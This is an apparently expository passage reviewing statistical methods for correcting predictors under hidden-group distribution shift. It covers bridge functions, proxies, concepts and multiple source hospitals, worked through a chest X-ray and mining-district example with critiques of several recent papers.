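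With the two better proxies, both the autoencoder and the continuous eigendecomposition recovered some of the performance lost to the shift. With the noisy proxy, the eigendecomposition did worse than the unadapted network. It scored about the same as a predictor built from the same density estimates without adaptation, so the correction added little or nothing, even though the researchers had given the method the true group means. The discrete algorithm had handled an equally noisy proxy, perhaps because its errors cancel. The continuous version forces the estimated group shares to lie between 0 and 1, which can prevent the errors from cancelling, and it also has to estimate densities.

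Alabdulmohsin and colleagues take the difference between the two autoencoders, 0.813 compared with 0.673, as evidence that the structure of the concepts and proxy matters. The comparison supports building the graph into the network, at least when the data follow that graph, as they did here by design. But the two networks differed in how they treated both the concepts and the proxy, and the researchers didn't test a version with the proxy and no concepts, so we don't know how much the concepts contributed to the 0.813.

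## Can the correction be made without reconstructing the hidden group?

The prediction for a patient at Q is an average over the groups, so the team needs only that average, not the groups themselves. Tsai and colleagues (2024) use this by looking for a function of the proxy and the concept that can stand in for the label, then averaging it over Q's patients. The hidden factor can now be continuous, such as the number of years a patient worked underground, and the team doesn't have to decide how many groups there are. But the method also needs concepts and proxies from Q, in addition to X-rays.

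Researchers call such a function a bridge function because it connects the proxy to the label. *Density Ratio-based Proxy Causal Learning Without Density Ratios* (Bozkurt, Deaner and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), who showed that two proxies of a hidden confounder can be enough to estimate a causal effect without recovering the confounder. Tsai and colleagues adapt this result to prediction, with the concept in place of the treatment and the X-ray as the second proxy.

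### Solving for the bridge function

A bridge function h(w, c) gives one number for each combination of proxy and concept. Among source patients with the same concept value and the same X-ray, its average must equal the disease rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[Y \mid c,x] = \sum_w h(w,c)\,p(w \mid c,x).$$

The cough patients from the previous section show how to find it. X is a shadow on the X-ray, C is lung scarring, W is an address in the old mining district, and Y is the disease. P's records on patients with scarring give these rates.

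| P's patients with scarring | Live in the district | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 53.3% | 60% |
| No shadow | 32.5% | 35% |

Each row gives one equation for the two unknown values:

$$0.60 = 0.533\,h(1,1) + 0.467\,h(0,1), \qquad 0.35 = 0.325\,h(1,1) + 0.675\,h(0,1).$$

The solution is h = 1.16 for patients in the district and −0.04 for those elsewhere. Among patients without scarring, 32.5% of those with a shadow and 24.0% of those without one are in the district, and 15% and 11.6%, respectively, have the disease. The solution for this group is h = 0.42 in the district and 0.02 elsewhere.

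Only averages of h have a meaning, so a value of 1.16 isn't anyone's risk of disease. Among former miners with scarring, 70% of whom live in the district, the average is 0.7 × 1.16 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.8. Among other patients with scarring, it is 0.2 × 1.16 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2. These are the true disease rates in the two groups, which the team never observed.

The team couldn't use the ordinary disease rate at each address instead, because that rate differs between the hospitals. Among patients with scarring who live in the district, 67% have the disease at P and 79% at Q. The rate is higher at Q because nearly all of these patients there are former miners. The bridge value is 1.16 at both hospitals.

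The earlier method also computes these numbers. The first column of its matrix A⁻¹B contains −0.04, the bridge value outside the district, and 1.2, the difference between the two addresses. The earlier method then decomposes the matrix to find the groups, a step the bridge method omits.

### Why the same function works at Q

The argument splits both sides of the defining equation by the hidden group. On the left, mediation means that the X-ray adds nothing once the concept and the group are known. On the right, the proxy depends only on the group. The equation becomes

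$$\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y \mid c,u]\,p(u \mid c,x) \;=\; \sum_u \Big[\sum_w h(w,c)\,p(w \mid u)\Big]\,p(u \mid c,x).$$

This holds for every X-ray. For each group, let g(u) be the difference between the disease rate and the bracket. The average of g is zero for every kind of X-ray, even though different X-rays weight the groups differently. If the weights vary enough, only g = 0 is possible, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c,u] = \sum_w h(w,c)\,p(w \mid u).$$

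Nothing in this equation depends on how common the groups are, so it also holds at Q. The team can then substitute it into the target prediction:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q[Y \mid x] &= \sum_{c,u} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid c,u]\;q(c,u \mid x)\\
&= \sum_{c,u}\sum_w h(w,c)\,q(w \mid u)\;q(c,u \mid x)\\
&= \sum_{w,c} h(w,c)\,q(w,c \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_q[h(W,C) \mid x].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses mediation and the assumption that disease rates within a group are the same at both hospitals. The second uses the bridge equation and the fact that p(w | u) = q(w | u). The third uses the proxy's independence to sum over the groups, which removes them from the formula.

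For Q's patients with a shadow, the calculation looks like this.

| Q's patients with a shadow | Share | Bridge value |
|---|---|---|
| Scarring, in the district | 38.7% | 1.16 |
| Scarring, elsewhere | 17.8% | −0.04 |
| No scarring, in the district | 27.0% | 0.42 |
| No scarring, elsewhere | 16.5% | 0.02 |

The weighted average is 55.9%, the same as the reconstructed groups gave. If a doctor has already noted scarring in a new patient with a shadow, the team can average over only the first two rows, which gives 78%.

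Some of this improvement comes from having more data about Q. The team could ignore the bridge, train an ordinary predictor on P's X-rays, notes and addresses, and average its outputs over Q's patients.

| Predicted chance of disease at Q | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| P's predictor, X-ray only | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| P's predictor with Q's notes and addresses | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| Bridge function | 55.9% | 32.8% |

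The extra data alone closes about half of the gap for patients with a shadow and a quarter of it for the others. A fair test of the bridge function therefore has to give the competing methods the same concepts and proxies from Q.

### What has to be true

The completeness condition says that if the average of g is zero for every X-ray, then g is zero. Among patients with the same concept value, the X-ray must vary enough with the hidden factor that no difference between groups can cancel out in every average. If former miners and other patients with scarring had the same X-rays, the two equations for h would be identical and would have many solutions. Tsai and colleagues state the condition for all concept values together, but their proof applies it to one value at a time, which requires a stronger condition. They also assume completeness in both populations, although the derivation above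 needs it only in the source.

The theorem also needs positivity, meaning that every group at Q also occurs at P. It also needs a bridge function h to exist, and whether one does depends on the proxy. If former miners were no more likely than others to live in the district, h would have the same average in both groups and couldn't match two different disease rates. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, call a proxy imperfect if two values of the hidden factor produce the same distribution of the proxy, and they use several source populations to compensate. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, study the related problem of estimating a causal effect in a new population. Their counterexample shows that if the proxy doesn't vary enough with the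 hidden groups, the data generally don't determine the effect.

For continuous data, Tsai and colleagues list conditions that guarantee a bridge function, but one is too strong for real images. Among patients with the same concept value, every X-ray feature that varies must be related to the proxy, here the patient's address. Random graininess in the film is unrelated to address, so the condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a bridge function, though one may still exist because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

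Unlike the reconstruction, the bridge method doesn't require address and disease to be unrelated within a group. It would still work if people in the district got the disease more often because they live far from a clinic. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues note that Miao's approach already allowed the proxy to affect the outcome. But address must still be unrelated to the X-ray and the scarring within each group, so dust that damaged residents' lungs would still be a problem.

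The team can also partly check the assumptions if the X-rays fall into more than two kinds. Among patients with scarring, each kind of X-ray has a district rate and a disease rate, which can be plotted as a point. With a yes-or-no proxy, the bridge equation implies that these points lie on a straight line. If they clearly depart from it, no bridge function fits the data, perhaps because the address is too crude for the number of hidden groups.

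### What Q has to supply

| | Reconstructing the groups | Bridge function |
|---|---|---|
| Data from P | X-rays, concepts, proxies, labels | The same |
| Data from Q for the correction | X-rays | X-rays, concepts, proxies |
| Data for each new prediction | X-ray | X-ray |
| Hidden factor | A chosen number of groups | Groups or a continuous quantity |
| Result | Predictions, group shares, disease rates by group | Predictions only |

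Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The correction needs a sample of Q's patients with recorded concepts and proxies, but after that the team can predict from the X-ray alone.

The extra requirement is hard to meet for a hospital that lacks labels because it can't pay specialists, since specialists usually record the concepts too. It is more reasonable when labels take years to arrive. If the label is whether a patient will need a knee replacement within five years, a radiologist at Q can note bone spurs and narrowed joints years before the outcomes are known.

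### Estimating the function from data

For continuous data, Tsai and colleagues estimate h in two stages, because they can't solve a small set of equations for each concept value. They use kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two cases are, and take the procedure from a method for estimating causal effects.

The first stage uses n₁ source cases to estimate how the proxy is distributed for a given X-ray and concept. The estimate is a weighted mixture of the proxies in those cases, with weights

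$$b(x,c) = \big(K_X \odot K_C + \lambda_1 n_1 I\big)^{-1}\big(k_X(x) \odot k_C(c)\big).$$

The matrices K_X and K_C hold the similarities between source cases, the vectors k_X(x) and k_C(c) hold their similarities to the new case, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A source case therefore gets more weight if both its X-ray and its concepts resemble those of the new case. The constant λ₁ keeps the weights stable.

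The second stage uses n₂ source cases with labels. For each one, it computes the average of h over the proxy distribution from the first stage, and then chooses the h whose averages best match the labels:

$$\min_h\; \frac{1}{2n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}\Big(y_j - \widehat{\mathbb{E}}_p\big[h(W,c_j) \mid c_j,x_j\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The first stage is needed even though P's records contain each patient's actual proxy. Regressing the label on the actual proxy and concept would give ordinary disease rates, such as the 67% for scarred patients in the district, and these rates change with the mix of groups.

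Tsai and colleagues then use Q's data to estimate the joint distribution of proxies and concepts for a given X-ray, and average h over it. For classification, they fit one bridge function per label and choose the label with the highest score.

### Simulated cases and rotated images

In the first experiment, Tsai and colleagues used the simulation from the 2023 paper, but with a continuous proxy and with targets in which the smaller source group's share ranged from 10% to 90%. They trained on 7,000 cases, tested on 2,000, and repeated the experiment ten times.

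The researchers plot the results without listing the scores. The bridge method's AUROC and accuracy stayed almost constant across all the targets and close to those of a model trained on target labels. The other methods, including both the eigendecomposition and autoencoder versions of the 2023 approach, got worse as the shift grew. Because the bridge method uses more data from the target, the researchers also gave the eigendecomposition the target proxies, but this didn't improve it.

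No competing method received the target concepts, which matter most in this simulation. Its published coefficients reverse the relation between inputs and concepts from one group to the other, so the mix of groups strongly affects what an input implies about the concepts. The bridge method can observe that relation directly in the target. It must still infer the relation between concepts and label, but that relation hardly depends on the group. Of the eight possible combinations of the three concepts, two have label rates that differ by 23 percentage points between the groups, and the other six differ by 3 points or less. A method that ignored the proxy and learned only how the target inputs relate to the concepts might have done nearly as well.

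The second experiment uses dSprites, a collection of simple computer-generated shapes. The input is a noisy 64 × 64 image of a heart, and the hidden factor U is its rotation, from 0 to 2π. In the source, smaller rotations are more common. In the target, all rotations between a and 2π are equally common, so raising a moves the target towards angles that are rare in the source. The label and proxy are

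$$Y = \tfrac14 C + \tfrac1{20}\sin(U) + \text{noise}, \qquad W = \cos(U) + \text{noise},$$

where the concept C is a number that depends on both the image and the rotation. With 7,000 training images, the bridge method kept its error low and nearly matched a model trained on target labels, while the errors of the other methods grew with a.

The result shows that the estimator can handle images and a continuous hidden factor. It is much weaker evidence about hidden confounding, because a heart looks different at every angle, so the image nearly determines U. That makes the problem close to covariate shift with too little overlap. Only 1.6% of source images are rotated by more than three-quarters of a turn, compared with 25% in a target where every angle is equally common. The other methods probably failed because they were trained on few such images.

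The proxy contributed little here either. Once C is known, the rotation changes the expected label by at most 0.05 in either direction, which is less than the random noise in the label. The proxy can't fully capture even this small effect, because rotations by θ and 2π − θ have the same cosine but opposite sines. No exact bridge function exists for this experiment, and the method succeeded because the part it couldn't represent was tiny.

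### The chest X-ray test

The third experiment uses real patient data from MIMIC-CXR, a database of chest X-rays and their written reports. The label, "No Finding", means that the report mentions no definite or possible abnormality. Tsai and colleagues used an embedding of the X-ray (a list of numbers from a pre-trained network) as the input and an embedding of the report from BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, as the concepts. They reduced each embedding to 64 numbers and used the patient's age as the proxy.

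The researchers created the shift by resampling. In the source, 10% of women and 90% of men had no finding. Across nine targets, the share rose to 90% for women and fell to 10% for men. Every population was half female, so 50% of its patients had no finding. A model trained on the source could use signs of the patient's sex as a shortcut, which would become misleading in the later targets. For each population, the researchers drew 1,000 cases each for training, validation and testing, and repeated the sampling five times.

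Models trained only on the source got worse as the shift grew. The adapted model recovered much of the performance of models trained on target labels, and Tsai and colleagues call the adaptation relatively successful.

The choice of label and concept makes this success hard to interpret. The "No Finding" labels come from software that reads the reports, and the concepts are embeddings of the same reports. To the extent that an embedding preserves what the software looked for, it determines the label. The best bridge function is then a text classifier that ignores age. The correction amounts to training that classifier on P's reports, applying it to Q's, and teaching an X-ray model to predict the result. This is reasonable, but it works because Q's reports nearly contain Q's labels. The experiment had no control that used the target reports without the proxy. A hospital with such reports could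 also run the labelling software on them and would not need adaptation.

Age is also a doubtful proxy. The researchers chose it because they expected older patients to have more findings, and they didn't test whether it met the method's assumptions. One hidden group consists of women without findings and men with them, and the other of women with findings and men without. Suppose patients with findings are 65 years old on average and those without are 50, regardless of sex. Both groups then have an average age of 57.5. If age depended only on whether there was a finding, its distribution would be identical in the two groups, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

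The same pattern would violate the method's assumption that age, the proxy, is unrelated to the image and report within a group. In the first group, the older patients would tend to be the men with findings, whose X-rays and reports differ from those of the women without findings, so age would be related to both. The image may also show age directly, for instance through wear in the spine, and a radiologist may mention such signs in the report.

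So the most realistic of the three tests supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem. It suggests that concepts recorded in the target domain can restore a predictor's performance when they nearly determine the label, but it doesn't show that a proxy corrected for a hidden group.

### Weak proxies and newer estimators

The bridge method avoids reconstructing the groups, but a weak proxy still makes it unreliable. With the weaker proxy from the previous section (district rates of 50% and 40%), the bridge values for patients with scarring would be 3.8 and −2.2 instead of 1.16 and −0.04. If the team overestimated the share of Q's shadow patients who had scarring and lived in the district by two percentage points, and underestimated the share who had scarring and lived elsewhere by the same amount, the predicted risk would be 12 points too high. With the original proxy, it would be 2.4 points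 too high.

Finding the bridge values is also harder because small errors in P's records can greatly change the solution. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the bridge equation has this problem in general for continuous data, which is why every practical method restricts the functions it considers. Tsai and colleagues' estimator does this with the penalty λ₂, which discourages large values of h.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure how much such a penalty helps when the aim is to estimate a treatment's effect. They define the strength κ of a pair of proxies as the smallest singular value of the matrix that relates them. Up to a constant, their bound on the error of the estimated bridge is

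$$\frac{1+M}{\sqrt{\kappa^2+\lambda}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \;+\; b \;+\; \frac{\lambda M}{\kappa^2+\lambda},$$

where n is the number of cases, d the number of basis functions that make up the bridge, M the size of the true bridge, b the error from using only those functions, and λ the penalty. A larger penalty reduces the first term, which comes from sampling, but increases the last one, which comes from shrinking the bridge. If κ² is much smaller than λ, the last term is close to M, so the error can be as large as the bridge itself. For hospital Q, a penalty that strong would flatten the difference between addresses and remove much of the correction.

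In simulations with 3,200 cases and the weakest proxies, the penalty reduced the median error of this bridge from 10.9 to 1.84. Even 1.84 is a large error because the bridge was standing in for a yes-or-no outcome.

A different kind of bridge function supplies weights instead of outcomes. It takes a proxy as input, and its average equals a ratio of probabilities, much like the proxy score in the previous section. These functions were unpopular because they seemed to require estimating that ratio, which is difficult for data with many variables. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the squared error so that the ratio disappears and only averages over observed data remain.

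The same algebra would apply to hospital Q. Writing s(w) for the score, the team would choose s to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathbb{E}_p[s(W) \mid X]^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_p[s(W) \mid X]\Big],$$

and then predict from the score as in the previous section. Address and disease would again have to be unrelated within each group. Bozkurt and colleagues tested their estimator on treatment effects, so its accuracy for this kind of prediction is unknown.

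Other estimators combine the two kinds of bridge. In *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues (2026) fit both with neural networks, which learn their own features instead of relying on a fixed kernel. Their estimate of a treatment's effect is correct if either bridge is correct, and it beat competing methods in most of their experiments. But weak proxies can make both bridges inaccurate. Wang and colleagues also combine two bridges, to estimate the probability that an outcome falls below a given threshold. With their weakest proxies and no penalty, the median of the largest bias across thresholds was about 4.4, even though a probability can only range from 0 to 1. With the penalty it was still about 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

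## Can several source populations replace the concepts?

If neither hospital has a radiologist's notes, a team can sometimes use data from several source hospitals instead. Tsai and colleagues show that labelled data from several sources can determine a bridge function (a function of the proxy whose average reproduces the expected label), provided that the sources differ in their mix of hidden groups. The team needs X-rays, proxies and labels from every source, and X-rays and proxies from Q, but no concepts from any hospital.

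### What a second hospital adds

In the concept method, each kind of X-ray gave an equation for the bridge. Without concepts, the team compares patients who have the same X-ray but attend different hospitals. The mix of groups now varies between hospitals, and each source r gives an equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_r[Y \mid x] = \sum_w m(w,x)\,p_r(w \mid x).$$

Suppose a second source, hospital R, also has labelled records of patients with a persistent cough. Former miners make up 60% of its patients, compared with 20% at P and 80% at Q, though no hospital recorded this.

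| | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: live in the mining district | 40% | 60% | 65.7% |
| Shadow: have the disease | 31.2% | 50.4% | unknown |
| No shadow: live in the mining district | 25% | 40% | 52% |
| No shadow: have the disease | 14.4% | 24.6% | unknown |

For patients with a shadow, the two equations are

$$0.312 = 0.4\,m_1 + 0.6\,m_0, \qquad 0.504 = 0.6\,m_1 + 0.4\,m_0,$$

so m is 0.888 for patients in the district and −0.072 for the others. Averaging these values over Q's patients with a shadow gives 0.657 × 0.888 − 0.343 × 0.072 = 55.9%. The same steps give 32.8% for patients without a shadow. Both figures are the true rates at Q. With a yes-or-no proxy, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through P and R on a graph of disease rate against district rate, and reading off the value for Q.

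One source isn't enough, because P's equation alone has many solutions. One solution is the ordinary disease rates at the two addresses, 45.6% and 21.6%. These rates reproduce P's 31.2% exactly, but they give the wrong figure for Q, 37.4%, because they depend on P's mix of groups.

Dropping the concept also removes the mediation assumption, so the X-ray can be related to the disease in any way within a group. But within each group, address must still be unrelated to both X-ray and hospital, and patients with the same X-ray must have the same disease rate at every hospital.

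### How many sources are enough?

Tsai and colleagues prove that the number of sources and the number of proxy categories must each be at least the number of groups. If former quarry workers formed a third group, the bridge would have to match three disease rates for each X-ray. A yes-or-no proxy gives it only two adjustable values, which usually can't match all three rates. A proxy with three categories gives it three values, but the team then needs three hospitals to supply three equations. The hospitals' mixes must also be linearly independent, so a third hospital whose patients were a blend of P's and R's would not supply a new independent equation.

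The result is unstable when the hospitals differ only slightly. If only 30% of R's patients were former miners, 47% of its patients with a shadow would live in the district, close to P's 40%. An error of one percentage point in R's disease rate would then change the prediction for Q by almost four points, compared with 1.3 points in the original example.

For a continuous hidden factor, no finite number of sources is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues give an example in which u ranges from −π to π and, for some X-ray, source r has the distribution

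$$p_r(u \mid x) = \frac{1+\cos(ru)}{2\pi}.$$

Suppose the team has k sources and its bridge is wrong by g(u) = cos((k+1)u) at each value of u. The average error in a population is then

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} g(u)\,p_r(u \mid x)\,du = \begin{cases} 0 & r = 1,\dots,k,\\ \tfrac12 & r = k+1.\end{cases}$$

The bridge fits every source perfectly but is off by one half in the next population. Adding that population as a source would expose the error, but an error of cos((k+2)u) would still go undetected. These undetected errors oscillate faster as k grows, so they become less plausible if the label varies smoothly with the hidden factor. Tsai and colleagues expect more sources to reduce the error in such cases, but leave the rate of improvement to future work.

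They also report a simulation in which two sources worked well with a continuous factor. The label was Y = (2U − 1)X and the proxy's average was 2U − 1, so the simple function m(w, x) = wx is an exact bridge. An estimator that favours smooth functions can come close to this bridge even though two sources don't rule out other functions.

### Three simulated tasks and a chest X-ray test

The main test reuses the two-group simulation from the 2023 paper without its concepts. Each task has three sources with 3,200 training cases each and a target with 9,600. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs.

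| Task | Share of one group, sources → target | Pooled source training | Multi-source bridge | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30% → 90% | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 40%, 50%, 60% → 90% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 70%, 80%, 90% → 40% | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge closes 59% of the gap between pooled training and training on the target in the first task, 77% in the second and 22% in the third. Tsai and colleagues say the second task had better results than the first because its sources are closer to the target. That can't explain the weaker result in the third task, whose nearest source is also 30 points away. The gain there, 0.009, is about the size of the variation between runs.

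These tasks test the proxy better than the earlier experiment with concepts did, because the method can no longer learn from the target's concepts and has to infer the change from the proxy. According to Tsai and colleagues' description, the competing methods didn't use the proxy, so the comparison doesn't show how much a simpler method could have gained from it.

A regression test shows the value of very different sources. The label was X in one group and −X in the other, and the first group made up 10% of one source and 90% of the other. Training on the pooled sources averaged the two slopes into a nearly flat line, while the bridge came close to a model trained on the target. The proxy in this test had almost no noise.

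The method helped little on the chest X-rays. Under the shift, it did slightly better than pooled training but no better than kernel models that used only source data. The hidden group's share was 10% in one source and 20% in the other, while the targets ranged up to 90%. With a yes-or-no proxy, extending a line through the two sources to a 90% target would multiply an error at the 20% point by eight. Each source also had only 250 training cases. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources were too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

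The proxy may also have contributed to the poor result, because without the radiology reports the correction could use only the patient's age. If the earlier success depended on the reports, the correction should do poorly without them, but the two tests also differed in sample size.

### When the proxy can't tell some groups apart

Suppose that 70% of former quarry workers live in the mining district, the same share as for former miners. Address then can't distinguish the two groups. Rahiminasab and colleagues put all values of the hidden factor that give the proxy the same distribution into one "latent equivalent class". The observed proxies are a mixture over these classes:

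$$p_r(w \mid x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x,r)\,p_j(w),$$

where π_j(x, r) is the share of class j among patients with X-ray x in source r.

Completeness would require the data to distinguish every value of the hidden factor. Rahiminasab and colleagues instead require the matrix of class shares, with one row per source and one column per class, to have rank equal to the number of classes. Q's mix of classes is then a weighted combination of the sources' mixes, so all bridge functions that fit the sources agree on the prediction for Q. If the proxy sorts the hidden factor's values into two classes, two hospitals could be enough, even when the factor has three groups or is continuous.

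But the bridges can all give the same wrong answer. Suppose miners and quarry workers have the same kinds of X-ray and are equally common at both P and R, but 80% of the miners with a shadow have the disease and 40% of the quarry workers with one do. The average is 60%, the figure for miners in the original example, so the data and the prediction of 55.9% for Q stay the same. The true rate at Q would be 38% if everyone in that class had worked in the quarry and 74% if they had all been miners. Q's X-rays and addresses would look identical in both cases.

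Rahiminasab and colleagues' compatibility assumption is meant to exclude this problem by requiring outcome differences to lie between classes. As they formalise it, the assumption covers only the sources, but the theorem also requires it to hold at Q. With two sources and two classes, the formalised version holds automatically.

### Choosing which proxies to collect

Proxies can be expensive, for example when an expert has to assess each case. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore propose PQAL ("proximal quasi-Bayesian active learning"), an algorithm that selects which cases to collect proxies for. It starts with labelled source cases and estimates how the proxy is distributed for each input and population. In every round, it requests proxies for the cases where this estimate is most uncertain. High uncertainty can mean that a population mixes the classes in a way not covered by the data so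 far. PQAL then updates its estimates and adjusts the bridge.

In the experiments, two of every five queries also returned the label, so a budget of 60 queries would yield 24 labels. The researchers used rotated images from dSprites, clinical records of premature infants from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), and socioeconomic records from US states (ACS Folktables). They simulated the hidden factor, proxy and label in all three datasets. The table gives the mean squared error at the smallest and largest of five shifts.

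| Method | dSprites | IHDP | Folktables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues' bridge | 0.054 → 1.071 | 0.034 → 0.110 | 0.034 → 0.150 |
| Pooled training with a few target labels | 0.187 → 1.256 | 0.057 → 0.086 | 0.038 → 0.158 |
| PQAL | 0.055 → 0.946 | 0.039 → 0.067 | 0.032 → 0.132 |
| PQAL's model with all target labels | 0.050 → 0.449 | 0.032 → 0.066 | 0.031 → 0.128 |

At the largest shift, PQAL closes nearly all of the IHDP gap between Tsai and colleagues' bridge and the model with all target labels, about four-fifths of the gap on Folktables, and a fifth on dSprites. But that bridge received no target labels. In the IHDP and Folktables simulations, the hidden factor is independent of the inputs within each population, so the best prediction is a single slope multiplied by a summary of the inputs. Two dozen labelled cases might be enough to estimate that slope without a proxy, and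 no competing method was fitted to the target labels alone.

The experiments don't test the theorem either. The proxies followed sine or cosine waves with four cycles over the range of the hidden factor, so up to eight values of that factor could have the same proxy distribution but very different outcomes. There were also infinitely many classes but only two sources, so the rank condition couldn't hold.

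All of these methods assume the team knows which population each record came from. In *Proxy-informed Bayesian Transfer Learning with Unknown Sources*, Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024) study a learner that may not know which observations came from similar tasks. Their model separates parameters shared by all tasks from those specific to each one, and assumes the proxy information doesn't depend on the shared parameters. The proxy information can therefore help only with how the tasks differ.

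### Labels from only one source

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) needs less data. It works with either one labelled source that has a proxy for the hidden factor, or several sources of which only one has labels. With several sources, the hospital's identity serves as the proxy. The method needs only X-rays from Q, and not until training is over. It assumes that the hidden factor consists of a finite number of groups.

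The method first splits the proxy's distribution for each X-ray into group shares and group-specific proxy rates. This usually has many solutions, so the researchers assume that for every group there is some X-ray for which the group's share is at least η, where η is above one half. If η is 1, some X-rays occur only among miners, and the district rate for those X-rays is the miners' own rate. Otherwise, the error in the estimated shares is at most a constant times

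$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1},$$

which is about 0.01 when η is 0.99, 0.125 when it is 0.9, and 2 when it is 0.6. The last value is useless as a bound on shares.

The cough example violates the assumption, because miners make up at most 40% of P's patients with either kind of X-ray. Real X-rays contain more detail, and Prashant and colleagues prove that η approaches 1 as the number of input features grows, if every feature adds enough information about the group. But features that informative would tend to reveal nearly every patient's group. The relation between X-ray and disease would then barely change between hospitals, leaving little to correct. The method is most useful when some X-rays reveal the group and many others don't.

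The theorem covers the group shares, but predicting disease also requires each group's disease rate. Knowing that, among patients with a shadow, 40% are miners and 31.2% have the disease doesn't determine the rate in each group. Prashant and colleagues train one predictor per group, weighted by the estimated shares, and reweight the groups at Q. If only one source has labels, separating the rates depends on each predictor generalising from the X-rays where its group dominates.

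They report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real data. In a simulation by Rahiminasab and colleagues, the method came last at four of five shift levels. But the method requires inputs that can reveal a group, and none could in that simulation because the inputs were unrelated to the hidden factor.

### A causal effect is a different quantity

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues estimate a causal effect instead of a prediction, so they need only proxies from the target, not its inputs. Suppose the figures for patients with a shadow described smokers instead. A smoker at Q would then have a 55.9% chance of the disease and a non-smoker 32.8%, a difference of 23 points. But 91% of Q's smokers are former miners, compared with 64% of its non-smokers, so part of the difference comes from mining.

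To estimate what would happen if everyone at Q smoked, or if nobody did, the team averages the group rates over all of Q's patients, 80% of whom are former miners. This gives 50.4% if everyone smoked and 38.2% if nobody did, so the causal effect of smoking is about 12 percentage points. A health official deciding whether to discourage smoking should use this difference, but a doctor assessing a particular smoker should use 55.9%, because smoking is also evidence of having worked in a mine.

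Both calculations can use the same bridge values. The prediction averages them over the addresses of Q's smokers, which requires q(w | x). The causal effect averages them over the addresses of all of Q's patients, which requires only q(w). In general, with E for the source population and † for a pseudoinverse, the theorem is

$$q(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = P(y \mid E,x)\,P(W \mid E,x)^{\dagger}\,Q(W),$$

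where do(x) means setting the treatment to x. The matrix P(W | E, x) must have rank at least equal to the number of groups for every x. In simulations, estimates got worse as this matrix came closer to losing that rank. A team can measure how close it is from source data and so recognise an unreliable estimate in advance.

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues applied the theorem to hotel searches on Expedia. The treatment was a hotel's position in the list, the outcome was whether the user clicked on it, and the proxy was its price range. They treated each hotel as a population, with 25 as sources and 18 as targets. Expedia had ranked the hotels at random in some searches, which gave the researchers a direct estimate of how often users would click on a hotel placed first. Their method's average error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the unadjusted click rate in the sources and 8.0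 for the targets' own unadjusted click rates. The method's confidence intervals overlapped those of the direct estimates for all 18 target hotels, although half of its intervals were at least 14 points wide.

### Concepts from one hospital or labels from many

For predicting the label at Q, the methods need the following data.

| Method | Sources with labels | Other source data | Data from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
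| Reconstructing the groups | One | Concepts, proxies | X-rays |
| Bridge with concepts | One | Concepts, proxies | X-rays, concepts, proxies |
| Bridge with several sources | At least as many as groups | Proxies | X-rays, proxies |
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | One | Proxies | X-rays |
| Prashant and colleagues, with several sources | One | X-rays from other hospitals | X-rays |

Annotating concepts takes specialists' time, and the methods that use concepts assume mediation. If hospital records already contain diagnoses and addresses, adding hospitals as sources could take less work than annotating X-rays. But the hospitals must differ substantially in their mix of groups, and patients in the same group with the same X-ray must have the same disease rate at every hospital. Each added hospital could violate the second requirement, for instance by using a different scanner or diagnosing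 the disease differently.

Extra sources also let the team test the correction before using it at Q, which a single source doesn't allow. With two hidden groups and three labelled hospitals, the team can fit the bridge on two hospitals, predict the disease rates at the third from its X-rays and addresses, and compare the predictions with the recorded diagnoses. If the predictions are wrong, the team has reason to distrust the correction.

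## How good must the concepts be?

A team with labels from only one hospital can't test its correction on another, so it depends heavily on its concepts. In the methods for hidden groups, those concepts have to meet two competing requirements. Within each group, they must account for all of the dependence between the X-ray and the label. They must also leave out much of what the X-ray shows, because the methods find the groups by comparing X-rays from patients with the same concept value.

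### Enough information, but not all of it

The first demand is mediation:

$$p(y \mid x, c, u) = p(y \mid c, u).$$

The easiest way to satisfy mediation is to include everything the X-ray shows in the concept. Suppose the radiologist's notes on the cough patients record both whether there is scarring and whether there is a shadow. In this example the X-ray shows only whether there is a shadow, so it can't add anything to the note, and mediation holds automatically.

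The method then fails for a different reason. Of P's patients with both scarring and a shadow, 53.3% live in the old mining district. For these patients, the matrix A that the reconstruction has to invert is

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.533\\ 1 & 0.533\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has identical rows, so it has no inverse. The bridge method also fails, because it needs one equation for each address and now has only one for both.

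A concept can also cause problems when it only partly determines the X-ray. In the original example, among patients with scarring, shadows are 40 percentage points more common in former miners than in others. If a more detailed note reduced that gap to 5 points, the determinant of A would fall from 0.05 to about 0.006, which is smaller than its typical sampling error with 600 patients.

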